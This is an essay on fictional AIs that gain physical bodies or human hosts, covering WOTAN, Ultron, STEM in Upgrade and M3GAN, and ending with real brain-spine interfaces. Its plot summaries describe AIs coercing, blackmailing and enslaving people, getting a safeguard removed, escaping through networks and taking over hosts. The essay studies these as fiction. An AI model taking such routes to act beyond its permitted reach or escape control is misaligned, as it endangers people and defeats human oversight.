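# Fictional AIs that seek bodies and human hosts to act in the physical world

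## Why a machine mind in a story needs a body

Science fiction has long featured artificial minds that can reason, talk and sometimes reach into computer networks, but cannot handle physical objects. Many stories about them centre on how the machine gains a way to do so. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), a program builds itself a series of robot bodies. In *Upgrade* (2018), a chip called STEM takes over the paralysed man who carries it in his spine. In *Transcendence* (2014), the uploaded scientist Will Caster heals injured people and links them to his own mind. Other machines have a child, or find people to work for them. Real AI systems also run on computers and need people or machinery to move anything, and researchers disagree about how much that would limit a very capable one.

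A disembodied AI runs on computers and has no body of its own with which to move or touch things. A chatbot on a phone, for example, can explain how to change a tyre but can't loosen a wheel nut. It lacks an actuator, which is any part that turns a signal into physical movement, such as the motor that lifts a garage door or the valve that lets water into a washing machine. The distinction isn't strict in practice, since a voice assistant that can switch on the heating controls an actuator, though it still can't fetch a blanket. In these stories, a person's muscles often serve as the AI's actuators.

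A fictional AI that needs a body can use a person as a host or as a recruited helper. A host is a person whose body the AI controls directly, with or without consent. A rough, small-scale comparison is a physiotherapist's electrical stimulator, which contracts a muscle whether or not the patient decides to move. A recruited helper keeps control of their own body and acts for the AI because it pays, persuades, deceives or threatens them. A courier who takes a job from an app, for a customer they will never meet, is in roughly that position. Unlike a host, the courier can get suspicious and go home.

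All of this stems from the physical-world bottleneck, the limit on what an AI can achieve because it depends on people, robots, materials and time to change anything outside computers. People face a similar limit when they build a house. Better software may finish the drawings in an afternoon, but the builders still have to wait for the bricks to arrive and the concrete to set.

### A body as a means and a body as an end

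The machines in these stories want bodies for two reasons, and the plots often mix them. In some stories, the machine needs moving parts to build something, fight someone, or keep people away from an off switch. In others, having a body is itself the goal, because the machine wants to feel, be human, or have offspring.

A rough way to tell whether a machine wants a body as a tool or for its own sake is to ask whether equipment or hired help could replace it. If the machine needs to move crates, a forklift or a warehouse worker would serve as well as a body of its own, and probably better. If it wants to know what touch is like, neither will help. The motive also affects how people can respond. Whoever owns the forklift has some leverage over a machine with a job to finish, and can refuse to help or set conditions. A machine that wants a body for its own sake can't have someone else satisfy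 that wish on its behalf. It tends to pursue one particular kind of body, usually a living human one, and the person who already has that body has the most to lose.

Whether the lack of a body would hold back a real AI is a question about its means of acting in the physical world. A story in which the machine longs to feel human can be good, but we can learn little from it about that question.

### Five routes and four questions

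Building bodies, as Ultron does, gives the machine parts that it alone controls, but something with hands has to make the first pair. Taking a host avoids this problem because the person already has working hands. However, the machine gets only one pair, and somebody has to bring it and the person together. A machine that links many people, as Caster does, gets more hands but depends on the link. A child can outlive its machine parent and go where the parent can't, but it takes time to arrive and may have plans of its own. Recruiting people is the least exotic route, since it needs no implant or factory, only a way to send a message and a reason for someone to act on it, but every helper is free to stop.

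Four questions make such different plots comparable:

- What can the machine not do alone?
- How does it get the means to do it?
- Whose help does it need?
- Where could someone have stopped it?

Anyone whose help the machine needs can also refuse, make a mistake or warn others, so the machine's helpers are usually a fair guide to its weak points.

### From a bronze head to WOTAN

Stories about artificial minds without bodies are older than computers. Medieval rumour credited the English scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste with a bronze head that could answer any question. According to the Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, these tales end badly, sometimes with a terrified layperson destroying the head. Without a body, the head cannot defend itself.

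Twentieth-century fiction added the idea that a mind without a body might use someone else's. In Curt Siodmak's novel *Donovan's Brain* (1942), a doctor keeps a dead millionaire's brain alive in a tank, and the brain begins to control the doctor. The brain is human, but later stories gave machines the same kind of control over people. In the film *The Invisible Boy* (1957), a laboratory supercomputer hypnotises a ten-year-old.

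*The War Machines*, a four-part *Doctor Who* serial by Ian Stuart Black, develops the idea much more fully. The BBC showed it between 25 June and 16 July 1966. The Doctor, the series' time-travelling hero, lands in 1966 London, where a problem-solving computer sits at the top of the newly opened Post Office Tower. The computer is called WOTAN, short for Will Operating Thought ANalogue, according to the official *Doctor Who* page for the serial.

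WOTAN, the computer in *The War Machines*, can calculate and print, and before long it can speak. Its makers plan to connect it within days to other computers around the world, including military ones. It has already concluded that the world can't progress with people in charge, but it cannot leave the room. TARDIS Guide's fan transcript of the story, which still carries a note asking for checks, shows step by step how the computer gets around this.

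WOTAN starts with the people nearest to it. Professor Brett, who built it, falls under its control while working late, followed by Major Green, the head of security. Green then rings a nightclub and connects the telephone to the computer. Dodo, the Doctor's travelling companion, picks up the receiver, hears a noise on the line and goes blank. WOTAN also takes over Krimpton, an electronics expert, while he is still protesting that machines cannot govern man.

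WOTAN now has people working for it and assigns their tasks through its printer. Green is to find sites around London. Krimpton is to write programs for armed "mobile computers" that can move freely and carry their own power. Skilled workers will be recruited by telephone, with one call each. A gang in a Covent Garden warehouse builds a War Machine from a blueprint and has it moving by the following day. A machine needs a body to build itself a body, so WOTAN first takes over human hosts and has them build the machines.

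WOTAN's control over its human hosts is incomplete, which makes them similar to recruited helpers and allows a prisoner to escape. WOTAN doesn't work anyone's limbs directly, as STEM does in *Upgrade*. It gives orders, and people carry them out with their own skills, which is why Krimpton is still able to program. They also keep some of their old loyalties. Polly, Brett's secretary, talks Green out of killing the prisoner, a sailor called Ben, by pointing out that WOTAN needs all the labour it can get. When Ben later slips out of the warehouse, she sees him go and raises no alarm. Green tells her that she is "an instrument only", with no friends and no will of her own, but she let Ben go because he was her friend.

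Polly's argument about labour is also the most sensible approach to managing the workers in the story. Green has a War Machine's gun tested on one of them and threatens to eliminate anyone who collapses, even though the machine cannot yet replace them.

WOTAN can be stopped at many points. Its telephone signal doesn't always take control of the listener. The Doctor hears it but manages to let go of the receiver, and comes away with a headache, and suspicious. Secrecy fails when a tramp looking for somewhere to sleep wanders into the warehouse. The workers kill him, and the newspaper report helps put the Doctor on the trail. When the army arrives, its rifles jam and its grenades won't go off near the War Machine. But the raid has brought the machine out before its programming is finished, and it stops by itself in front of the Doctor. The physical world is the bottleneck, because however fast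 WOTAN thinks, its attack has to wait for welding, wiring and tests.

WOTAN acts through many machines and people, but only WOTAN can order an attack. The Doctor traps a second War Machine inside a square of electrified cable, changes its program and sends it up the Tower, where it shoots WOTAN to pieces. The other machines stand still, waiting for orders, and the people WOTAN controlled recover.

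WOTAN wants the bodies it uses only for what they can do. The War Machines are ugly and useful, and WOTAN shows no curiosity about what it would be like to be one, or to be Polly.

### Why film favours a visible body

WOTAN is a bank of computers that whirs, prints and groans. It is hard to hold a family audience for four episodes with that alone, and the serial puts most of its menace into things people can watch: blank faces, and a large machine knocking over crates in the market. The production could afford to build only one War Machine, so it changed the number on the prop to suggest a dozen. Gerald Taylor operated the prop and also voiced WOTAN.

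A Royal Society report identifies embodiment, usually in human form, as one of the dominant features of AI stories in the English-speaking West. The report came out of a joint project with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, which brought more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, historians, journalists and policymakers, to four workshops between May 2017 and May 2018. The report offers three explanations for this feature. People consider themselves the most intelligent animals, so they imagine any other intelligence in human form, as they did with gods and angels. Fictional machines tend to do human jobs, so they look like the people they replace; C-3PO in *Star Wars*, for example, is a metal translator and diplomat. Film and television also need bodies on the screen, and the simplest way to provide them is to use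 actors.

The last of these explains most about stories in which a machine seeks a body. The disembodied AIs that the Royal Society lists as exceptions all come from prose: the worldwide system in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the mainframe in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, and the benevolent Minds of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. A novelist can describe a mind's thoughts at length without giving it a face. Films have also featured disembodied AIs, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and the title computer of *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), but people had already connected those two machines to a spaceship and to nuclear missiles, so they could act in the physical world without finding a body.

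A body on screen also changes how an audience judges the mind behind it. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the moral standing of AI, argues this from Neill Blomkamp's short films about robots. Viewers respond directly to a robot's face, voice and physical presence, without working through an abstract philosophical argument. This is a critic's reading, with no audience experiment behind it, but it would help explain why films so often feature machines that want a body for its own sake. An actor can show longing much more easily than a practical need for a body.

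Financial incentives also favor AIs with bodies. The Royal Society quotes the director Lana Wachowski's complaint that studios approve films based on past films, and it blames this habit for the lasting prominence of the Terminator, which British news media use to illustrate AI safety. AIs in Japanese fiction also tend to have bodies, but the bodies need not be threatening. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat who is a friend.

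The Royal Society worries that the focus on humanlike robots may draw public debate away from issues that are harder to picture, such as the robustness of digital infrastructure, bias in automated decisions, and privacy. Discussion of the future of work is similarly skewed if it considers only robots that take over whole jobs. These conclusions come from expert discussions, and the Royal Society states that it did not carry out a systematic review, so they are better evidence of what specialists noticed than of how common each kind of story is. The 2018 report also describes much of what AI stories focus on as decades if not centuries away, a judgement that looks less safe now that language models can hire people and operate robots.

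Part of this criticism does not apply to stories that begin with a disembodied machine, because they have to show what the machine depends on. *The War Machines* spends much of its running time on recruitment, premises, deliveries and testing. WOTAN's most useful piece of equipment is a telephone, but the title refers to the machines that roll through the streets.

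## Ultron builds its own bodies

Ultron, the villain of *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), wakes up in a building that already has robots, whereas WOTAN had to take over people before it could get a machine. Joss Whedon wrote and directed the film, and James Spader plays Ultron. The character begins as a defence program that Tony Stark, a billionaire inventor and member of the Avengers superhero team, hopes will protect the planet.

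Ultron goes through several bodies, each better than the last, and makes all of them from other people's property. For most of them, it also needs a particular person.

### Stark's robots and Strucker's base

Stark couldn't finish the program alone. At the start of the film, the Avengers raid a base in Sokovia, a fictional country in Eastern Europe. They capture the base's commander, Baron Strucker, and take a sceptre he has been using in experiments on people. Stark and his teammate Bruce Banner discover an artificial intelligence in the sceptre's gem and use it to complete Ultron without telling the others. Judging by how the team reacts to a similar plan later in the film, several of them would have objected.

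Ultron wakes while the Avengers are having a party. It concludes that the way to bring peace is to get rid of humanity, and it attacks J.A.R.V.I.S., Stark's AI assistant. Then, as Ferdy on Films' *Avengers* describes, it takes over Stark's robots and builds itself a crude body. The Avengers destroy that body, but Ultron escapes through the internet. Stark owned the robots and the network and had connected them, so Ultron didn't have to recruit anyone.

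One of the stolen robots also flies off with the sceptre, a solid object that the program could not send over a network.

Ultron rebuilds itself in Strucker's base, where the Avengers had taken Strucker and the sceptre but left the equipment behind. It uses the equipment to improve its body and build an army of drones. The film covers this step quickly, though it is the hardest one to believe. A factory needs metal, power and spare parts, and its machines jam. Syfy's *Ultron fights the Watcher himself* puts Ultron's whole time in the film at a couple of days, and a real factory might wait that long for one replacement part.

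### Two helpers, a smuggler and a geneticist

Ultron can't get everything it needs from Strucker's base, so it recruits Wanda and Pietro Maximoff, twins who gained superhuman abilities in Strucker's experiments. Pietro moves extremely fast. Wanda can read minds, move objects without touching them and make people see visions. They hate Stark because weapons from his company killed their parents, and Ultron gives them a chance to hurt him. They stay with Ultron because it hasn't told them that it means to kill everyone.

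Ultron and the twins visit Ulysses Klaue, a South African arms dealer and smuggler who has a stock of vibranium. This fictional metal can absorb, store and release the energy of a blow. It comes only from the African kingdom of Wakanda, so Ultron can't have it manufactured. Ultron pays Klaue by transferring money into his accounts, one of the few parts of the plan it can carry out entirely by computer. When Klaue then compares it to Stark, Ultron cuts off his arm.

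The Avengers arrive at this point and might have stopped the plan, but Wanda disables them with visions. Banner, who turns into the Hulk when he is angry, goes on a rampage through Johannesburg. The public outcry drives the team into hiding, so two people with a grudge have given Ultron more time than its drones could.

To make its final body, Ultron needs Helen Cho, a geneticist in Seoul and friend of the Avengers whose technology produces synthetic tissue. Ultron uses the sceptre to enslave her. The Direct's *Ultron Finally Became What Tony Stark Built Him For* explains that she then starts building the body from synthetic tissue and vibranium in a machine called the Regeneration Cradle. The sceptre's gem, the Mind Stone, ends up in the body's forehead. Like the people WOTAN controlled, Cho keeps her skills, which Ultron needs. By this time Ultron has an army, plenty of money and everything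 on the internet, but it still can't make the body without Cho and her equipment.

### How Ultron loses the body

Ultron has to copy its mind into the new body, which takes time. Wanda couldn't read Ultron's mind while its body was all metal, but now she can, and she finds its plan for human extinction. She and Pietro change sides. She also frees Cho from the sceptre's control, and Cho stops the transfer. Ultron loses all three of its helpers in Seoul within moments because the living tissue it wanted in its new body lets a telepath read its mind.

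Three of the Avengers get the body away from Ultron, and Stark and Banner decide to load it with J.A.R.V.I.S., which had survived Ultron's attack by spreading itself across the internet. The rest of the team fights over the decision until Thor, a Norse god and fellow Avenger, brings the body to life with lightning from his hammer. It becomes the Vision, who joins the Avengers. Philosophy Now's *Avengers Age of Ultron* argues against calling the film anti-technology, since the Avengers defeat one AI by creating another. The episode also shows that an AI that orders a body from a laboratory risks someone loading a different mind into it first.

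J.A.R.V.I.S. is also the reason Ultron builds a physical weapon. A program that is loose on the internet and wants everyone dead would presumably start with nuclear missiles, and Ultron does try to get the launch codes, but J.A.R.V.I.S. hides online and delays the attempt. Ultron instead uses the rest of the vibranium to build a machine in the Sokovian capital that will lift a large piece of the city into the sky and drop it.

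The machine nearly works. When Pietro dies in the battle, Wanda leaves her post and destroys Ultron's main body in revenge. While she is away, an ordinary drone reaches the machine and sets it off, but Stark and Thor shatter the falling rock. The Vision has already shut Ultron out of the internet, so it can't escape that way again. The Vision then destroys the last drone.

In BrainFacts' *Building Ultron*, Dwayne Godwin thinks Ultron lost because it had bodies: "once he placed himself in a bottle he could be defeated". He thinks a rogue AI should be remote and alien. He is about half right, because having bodies made Ultron vulnerable only once the Vision closed the network. Ultron had a body soon after it woke, and losing that one did it no lasting harm because the network was still open.

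### Why it wants one best body

Ultron already has plenty of drones by the time it gets to Seoul, so the purpose of the new body isn't obvious. A practical explanation is that vibranium is scarce and there is only one gem, so Ultron can make at most one extraordinary body. In the comics, adamantium, an almost indestructible alloy, is also scarce, so the main Ultron has a body made of it while the others are made of steel or a lesser grade of the alloy.

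Scarcity keeps Ultron from having two such bodies, but it doesn't explain why Ultron needs one. After losing the body in Seoul, Ultron uses drones and leftover vibranium to continue its plan to kill everyone, and comes very close to succeeding. Because equipment could replace the body in this plan, Ultron seems to want the body mostly for its own sake.

In Phil de Semlyen's Empire interview *Joss Whedon Talks Avengers*, Whedon calls Ultron "genuinely disturbed" and "not a creature of logic". Spader told Total Film, as Collider reported, that Ultron is a new being and in many ways a child, though a very powerful and smart one. Collider speculated that this might be why the trailer used "I've Got No Strings", a song from Disney's *Pinocchio*. Pinocchio is a puppet who wants to be a real boy, and Ultron, having broken free of control, wants a body of flesh.

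Reporters also asked Whedon whether Stark and Ultron were versions of Frankenstein and his monster. According to Uproxx's *Joss Whedon on creating his beautiful monster*, he answered that the Marvel universe has a lot of Frankensteins, and that people who think they have the next big idea usually have a very bad one. These are publicity interviews, so they are better evidence of the film-makers' aims than of the finished film. Still, they match the plot, in which an angry and immature mind chooses a body to suit its feelings and then has to carry out its plan without that body.

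The studio also needed Ultron to have a main body. Marvel captured Spader's face and movements as well as his voice, and its president, Kevin Feige, said they had not hired him to do a robot voice. Such a performance would be difficult to spread across an army of identical drones. The Royal Society's point about films needing actors applies to Ultron as much as to any humanlike robot.

### Ultron in the comics

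The writer Roy Thomas and the artist John Buscema created Ultron for Marvel's comic *The Avengers* in 1968. It first appears in issue 54, dated July, disguised as a villain called the Crimson Cowl. Issue 55 introduces it by name, as the robot Ultron-5. Ultron also hypnotises Edwin Jarvis, the Avengers' butler, into working for it as the Crimson Cowl, and leads a gang of human criminals, the Masters of Evil. One of them, the Black Knight, betrays the others.

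This Ultron had a body from the start. Hank Pym, a founding member of the Avengers, built it as a robot and based its mind on his own brain patterns. After rebelling, Ultron hypnotises Pym, the person best placed to stop it, into forgetting that the robot ever existed. It then improves and rebuilds itself several times.

The Vision first appears in issue 57, dated October 1968. In the comics, Ultron creates him as a weapon to destroy the Avengers, but he joins them instead. The film keeps the android's change of sides but makes him a body that Ultron intends to live in. This is a large change to Ultron's motive, because in the 1968 comics he has no wish to become the Vision.

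In later comics, Ultron depends more on others. Like WOTAN at first, it needs someone else to build for it once it has lost every body. Two versions of Ultron brainwash heroes into rebuilding it. The Avengers also discover that Ultron hid a program in the Vision and two other robots it made, compelling the robots to rebuild it without knowing they are doing so. In a more recent story, Ultron holds a council with a million other versions of itself, deletes those whose ideas it rejects, and rewards those with useful new ideas by giving them bodies.

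In a storyline in *The Mighty Avengers*, which Brian Michael Bendis and Frank Cho launched in 2007, Ultron takes a living person, Tony Stark, as its host. By this point Stark has integrated his Iron Man armour with his own biology, so a program that gets into the armour can also get into him. Ultron transforms Stark's body into a metal-skinned woman who looks like the Wasp, another Avenger, and gains control of all Iron Man's technology. The same integration makes Ultron vulnerable to a computer virus, which Ares, the god of war, uses to wipe Ultron's program from the armour.

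Whedon probably had this story in mind when he said that Ultron was at one point a beautiful woman and that he wasn't using that version, as reported in ComicBookMovie's *Joss Whedon Dishes On 'The Vision'*. He also said he hadn't gone back to the comics at all while writing the film. He worked from his memory of a robot who had been angry for about 50 years.

### What happens when Ultron gets the body

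Marvel's animated series *What If...?* changes one event in a familiar story and follows the consequences. In "What If... Ultron Won?", first shown on 29 September 2021, the Avengers fail to steal the Cradle and Ultron completes the transfer. It kills Stark and fires the world's nuclear missiles. Thanos, the main villain of the later Avengers films, then arrives with a nearly complete set of gems like the one in Ultron's forehead. Ultron cuts him in half, takes the gems, and goes on to destroy one inhabited planet after another.

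This version gives the best reason to want the body as a tool, since with it Ultron destroys the Earth, which the film's Ultron could not do. But most of the body's power comes from the Mind Stone, and much less from the tissue and vibranium that took recruiting and smuggling to obtain. Syfy quotes the narrator, a cosmic observer called the Watcher, crediting the "infinite power of the Mind Stone" for the Earth's destruction.

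Ultron also keeps its army of drones. Gizmodo's *What If Finally Gave the MCU an Age Worthy of Ultron* describes a prime unit in the android body with the drones under it, and calls it something of a mystery that Natasha Romanoff and Clint Barton, two Avengers without superpowers, are still alive. The android body can only be in one place, and Ultron leaves the search for survivors to the drones.

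Getting the body doesn't satisfy Ultron either. Once there is nothing left to destroy, Ultron shows no interest in living in the body, and the Watcher calls it "a program without a purpose", sentenced to spend eternity alone. Then Ultron hears the Watcher talking and realises that other universes exist, which gives it a purpose again.

### *VisionQuest* gives Ultron a second chance

*VisionQuest*, an eight-part Disney+ series that ran from 13 October to 10 November 2026, changes the end of the 2015 film. According to Inverse's *How The Heck Is Ultron Alive In VisionQuest?*, the Vision absorbed Ultron's code before destroying the last drone, so Ultron has spent years imprisoned in the body it had once ordered for itself.

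Ultron gets control of the Vision's body by persuading him to hand it over. Ultron can go online from its prison, and it secretly tells a bounty hunter where to find the Vision. In the fourth episode, the Vision is losing a fight with an android called Jocasta, and Ultron offers to take over, promising to get them out safely and not to kill her. The Vision agrees. Ultron then locks him and the other AIs in his head out of the controls and sings "I've Got No Strings". The Direct treats the scene as the completion of the 2015 plan, 11 years later. Ultron needed a smuggler, a geneticist and a magic sceptre to get this far in the film, while in the series it spends half the story earning the Vision's trust.

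In the next episode, Ultron gives the body up. The Vision can regain control only by lowering a firewall, which will also let Ultron escape into the digital world, and Ultron persuades him to do it. Ultron had seemed to want this body more than anything, but it leaves after about an episode, which suggests that it cared more about being free of the Vision than about keeping the body.

By the end, the person who most wants the Vision's body is a human, Virgil Horton, who put it back together while working at a secretive agency. GamesRadar+'s *VisionQuest episode 8 ending explained* describes his plan to move his own mind into it and live with Jocasta, whom he built to house the mind of his dead partner, the scientist Jo Carrington. Horton had the skills, laboratory and access that Ultron had to steal or borrow in 2015, and he did part of the work with resources he diverted from the agency.

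Ultron builds its last body without a factory, from a swarm of nanobots, microscopic robots that can control people's minds. The scientist Carrington invented them before she died and locked them in a vault that opens only with biological markers from her company's founders. The android Jocasta has been killing those founders to collect the markers. When Virgil's side shoots her, she merges the nanobots with Ultron, which forms them into a body and crushes Virgil to death.

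Ultron tries again to wipe out humanity, and the Vision stops it by trapping it in a simulated television sitcom and talking to it about grief. SlashFilm's *VisionQuest's Finale Finally Pays Off A Story Marvel Started* traces Ultron's hatred of people to a fear of being alone, which fits Spader's 2015 description of Ultron as a dangerous child. The Vision also puts pressure on Ultron, because the simulation is burning out both their cores and will kill them if neither gives way. Ultron shuts down the nanobots but keeps a few, telephones the Vision to say it has survived, and goes off to see the world.

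## STEM takes over a paralysed man in Upgrade

STEM, the chip in *Upgrade* (2018), acts through the body of Grey Trace, a paralysed mechanic, instead of building its own. For much of the film, Grey agrees to let it do a little more each time. STEM does most of its damage with Grey's arms and legs, so the story doesn't need an army of robots, which the budget of about $3 million wouldn't have covered. Leigh Whannell wrote and directed the film and shot it in Melbourne, his home town.

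### From permission to control

Grey, who lives in 2046, repairs old cars and dislikes computers. He and his wife, Asha, deliver one of the cars to Eron Keen, a young technology billionaire, who shows them STEM, a chip that can control a person's movements. On the way home, their self-driving car malfunctions and crashes. A gang of four then attacks the couple, murders Asha and shoots Grey in the neck, severing his spinal cord. He comes home months later unable to use his arms or legs, and his mother, Pamela, looks after him.

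Grey gives his first permission after a suicide attempt, when Eron persuades him to accept the implant. STEM reconnects his brain to his body, and he can walk again. Eron also has him sign a non-disclosure agreement that requires him to pretend he is still paralysed. At this stage Grey decides on every movement and the chip carries it out.

While Grey is going through drone footage of the murder, STEM starts speaking in his mind and offers to help him get revenge. Grey had agreed only to a chip that moved his limbs, but STEM quickly identifies one of the killers, Serk Brantner, and Grey accepts its help.

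Serk comes home to find Grey searching his house and attacks him. STEM asks for "permission to operate independently" (quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Upgrade review*), and Grey grants it. STEM kills Serk with Grey's hands while Grey looks on. Later, in a bar, Grey lets STEM torture a second attacker, Tolan, this time not in self-defence. Tolan gives up the name of the ringleader, Fisk, before he dies.

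Eron has been tracking the chip and tries to shut it down remotely. As Grey's legs begin to fail, STEM directs him to Jamie, a hacker, who removes STEM's input guard, the restriction that had made it wait for Grey's permission. Fisk is about to arrive, so Grey has little time to ask what else the guard was for.

When Grey wants to give up the hunt, STEM warns him that Fisk will track them down and kill them, and reveals that it can now move his body freely. It uses Grey to drive to Fisk, and on the way it crashes an automated car into Cortez, the detective following them.

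When STEM tries to kill Cortez, Grey regains enough control to stab his own hand, and then appears to shoot himself. He dreams that he wakes up in hospital, able to move, and that Asha tells him he has been unconscious for two days since their car crash. In reality, STEM tells Cortez that the strain has broken Grey's mind, then kills her and walks out in Grey's body.

### The same plot from STEM's side

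Grey gives STEM more control only when he is in trouble, and STEM arranged most of that trouble. Eron built the chip, but he confesses before he dies that it has long dominated his life in its effort to become human. Den of Geek's *Upgrade Ending Explained* concludes that STEM blackmailed Eron for years while helping him build his company, and that it forced him to hire the men who killed Asha. Fisk tells Grey that they were hired only to paralyse him so that he could receive the implant.

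The shooting gave STEM a host whose brain could no longer move his limbs and who had a reason to accept a chip. Grey distrusts computers and would surely have refused if he had not been injured.

Grey thinks he is solving his wife's murder, but he is helping STEM kill the witnesses. Den of Geek lists three things STEM gains from Grey's revenge: the deaths of the hired men, who could lead an investigator to Eron; the death of Eron, who could report STEM or make another; and the collapse of Grey's mind.

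STEM needed a lot of help before it could control a body. Eron supplied the money and technology, and Fisk's gang carried out the violence. Someone also had to perform an operation, with the patient's consent, and Jamie later had to remove the input guard. STEM recruited Eron by threatening him, and Eron hired the gang, so Fisk had no reason to suspect that he was working for STEM.

Through Eron, STEM could already run a company, hire killers and arrange surgery, so it had largely overcome its inability to act in the physical world before it had a body. It goes to such lengths to take over one man because it wants to be human. Grey makes an excellent fighter, but Eron could have paid for more fighters. If STEM had only wanted more people to act for it, it might have tried to link many hosts, as Will Caster does in *Transcendence*.

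Den of Geek asks why STEM didn't make Eron install it with full control from the beginning, and says it has no answer. The ending suggests a partial answer. Grey can still fight for control of his own hand after Jamie removes the guard, so STEM also needed to break his mind. But this doesn't explain why the chip had a guard at all. One guess is that Eron kept it as a last protection, which would fit with his attempt at a remote shutdown.

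Den of Geek also asks why Eron didn't break the chip during the operation and call it an accident, which is harder to explain. He was frightened of STEM, and that may have stopped him. But the operation was probably the best opportunity anyone had to destroy STEM, because it was then a small object in somebody else's hands.

Cortez comes closest to stopping STEM afterwards. She sees drone footage of Grey's wheelchair approaching Serk's house, but rules him out because she believes he can't move. The non-disclosure agreement has kept Grey in the wheelchair, which hides STEM's ability to move him. When Cortez finds the chair abandoned at the bar, she visits Grey and plants a listening device on his jacket. Pamela eventually tells her about the chip, but by then STEM no longer needs anyone's permission to act.

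Whannell later helped develop a television series in which the government would have used an evolved STEM, in a new host, to fight crime. The series no longer appears to be in development, according to Looper's *Marshals Actor Logan Marshall-Green Starred In A Near-Perfect Sci-Fi Horror Movie* (2026).

### How to act a body that someone else moves

In Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Leigh Whannell Talks UPGRADE, Cronenberg Movies & Making Perfect Audience Moments* (2018), Whannell says he started with an image of a quadriplegic man under a computer's control and became interested in the technology later. He recalls working backwards from the image, asking himself how the man came to be paralysed and "What does the computer want?" D Magazine (2018) instead reports that he was inspired by *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil's book about AI and the merging of people with computers. If the image came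 first, Whannell had a host before he had a reason for STEM to want one, which may be why STEM's plan is so roundabout.

Whannell told Birth.Movies.Death. that technology doesn't terrify him, but he is suspicious of how much of ourselves we give to it. He wanted to combine voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa with the body horror of the director David Cronenberg, whose films make the human body itself frightening. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Saw' mastermind Leigh Whannell on his new sci-fi movie* (2018), he describes Grey as "an analog human" whose skills have become obsolete without anyone meaning him harm. The small permissions Grey gives STEM fit this worry better than the conspiracy to have him shot, because most people who hand some control to a voice assistant do it for convenience.

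Whannell also called the film "my version of The Terminator" in Fandom's *Why ‘Upgrade’ is Leigh Whannell’s ‘Terminator,’ Not His ‘Venom’*. Unlike the Terminator, STEM has no body for an actor to play, so Logan Marshall-Green, who plays Grey, had to make his limbs look controlled by STEM while his face showed Grey's own reactions. amNewYork quotes Whannell's direction in the script: "Grey watches himself do these things with astonishment".

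Rue Morgue's *Exclusive “UPGRADE” Interview, Pt. 2* has the best account of how Marshall-Green and Whannell developed STEM's movements. Marshall-Green sent Whannell videos of possible movements from his back garden. He wanted STEM to move like bamboo, supple and efficient rather than hard, and he worked with Darin Inkster, a movement coach from Cirque du Soleil, to straighten his posture. He then did a month of fight training. He had to keep his face from joining in the movements, so he tickled it before each run-through to relax it. He and Whannell came to call the film a "head-on-a-stick" story.

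Simon Maiden, who voices STEM, sat in a separate booth on set and talked to Marshall-Green through an earpiece, so to the crew Marshall-Green appeared to be arguing with himself. The crew also strapped a phone under his clothes and locked the camera to its movements, so the picture tilts when his body does.

Whannell wrote the fight with Serk as a brutal scene and realised it was funny only when he saw the footage. Grey breaks plates over a man's head and looks appalled. The joke works because the audience can see that STEM, not Grey, is controlling his body, which would be hard to convey through dialogue. The humour also makes losing control of one's body look like fun.

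### A disabled critic's objection

In Lewton Bus' *Disability in Film*, a disabled critic who enjoyed the action scenes objects that Grey counts as a hero only while a chip controls his body. In the critic's view, his life before the operation is something to escape from, and afterwards his disability hardly matters because he can beat up anyone in the room. The review compares him with Furiosa in *Mad Max: Fury Road*, whose crude mechanical arm lets her drive and grip things, and with Professor X of the *X-Men*, who uses a wheelchair and is a hero regardless.

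The implant turns out to be a trap, but the critic argues that no moral at the end can undo an hour of making the chip look cool. The critic seems right about the effect on an audience, and Whannell's account supports this. He told Birth.Movies.Death. that he wanted people to cheer when the action started.

The plot uses other people's assumptions about disability. Cortez wrongly rules Grey out as a suspect because he uses a wheelchair, although he is no longer paralysed by then. Marshall-Green met a quadriplegic man while preparing for the role and told Inverse that the man's hands became vital to how he played Grey. The film gives less attention to how such a man might live without a miracle cure, and STEM's plan depends on Grey being unwilling to try living that way.

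### M3GAN asks for a body

*M3GAN 2.0* (2025), which Gerard Johnstone wrote and directed, also puts an AI inside a person, but here the implant is a human villain's idea. M3GAN is a robot doll that went on a killing spree in the 2022 film. It lost its body but survived by saving a copy of its program in the smart home of Gemma, the engineer who built it. When a military android called AMELIA escapes from its controllers, M3GAN offers to help stop it in return for a new body.

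Gemma can bargain with M3GAN over a body because M3GAN can't build one by itself. She first puts the program into a small, harmless companion robot and tells it to prove that she can trust it. She and her team later build it a full body. STEM avoids this kind of scrutiny by making sure Grey never knows what he is bargaining with.

Gemma's ally Christian, a campaigner against AI, then turns out to have been operating AMELIA as a remote-controlled drone to frighten governments into banning AI. He disables both androids and orders his people to put a neural implant in Gemma to enslave her, so the character who wants a human host is himself human. M3GAN has already uploaded itself into the implant and helps Gemma escape. It shares her head briefly, then returns to its robot body.

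AMELIA, which becomes self-aware after a reboot, needs only a person's hand. It kills Christian and takes his because the lock on the vault it wants to enter recognises the hand's shape. M3GAN eventually destroys itself along with AMELIA. It survives again as a backup, this time on Gemma's computer, where it once more has no body and needs Gemma.

### Brain–spine interfaces carry the patient's own commands

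Researchers have built devices that do part of what STEM does at first, when it only relays Grey's commands. One such device, a brain–spine interface, bypasses the damaged part of the spinal cord. One implant records activity in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. A computer uses this activity to identify the movement the patient is attempting, and a second implant stimulates the spinal cord below the injury to make the muscles contract.

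Lorach and colleagues (2023) tested a brain–spine interface on one man in *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface*. According to the review *Deep Brain Stimulation and Brain–Spine Interface for Functional Restoration*, he was 38 and had injured his neck in a cycling accident ten years earlier. With the device he could stand, walk and climb stairs, and he said controlling his legs felt natural. It took a few minutes to calibrate and stayed reliable for a year, including when he used it alone at home. After training with it, he could also walk on crutches with the device switched off, so it had helped his nervous system recover.

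The computer does more than relay the brain's signals. Another review, *Next-Generation Neurotechnologies Inspired by Motor Primitive Model for Restoring Human Natural Movement*, explains that the brain's commands can start preprogrammed patterns of stimulation. The patient decides to take a step, and the software largely determines which muscles work and when. STEM works similarly for Grey before it starts speaking to him.

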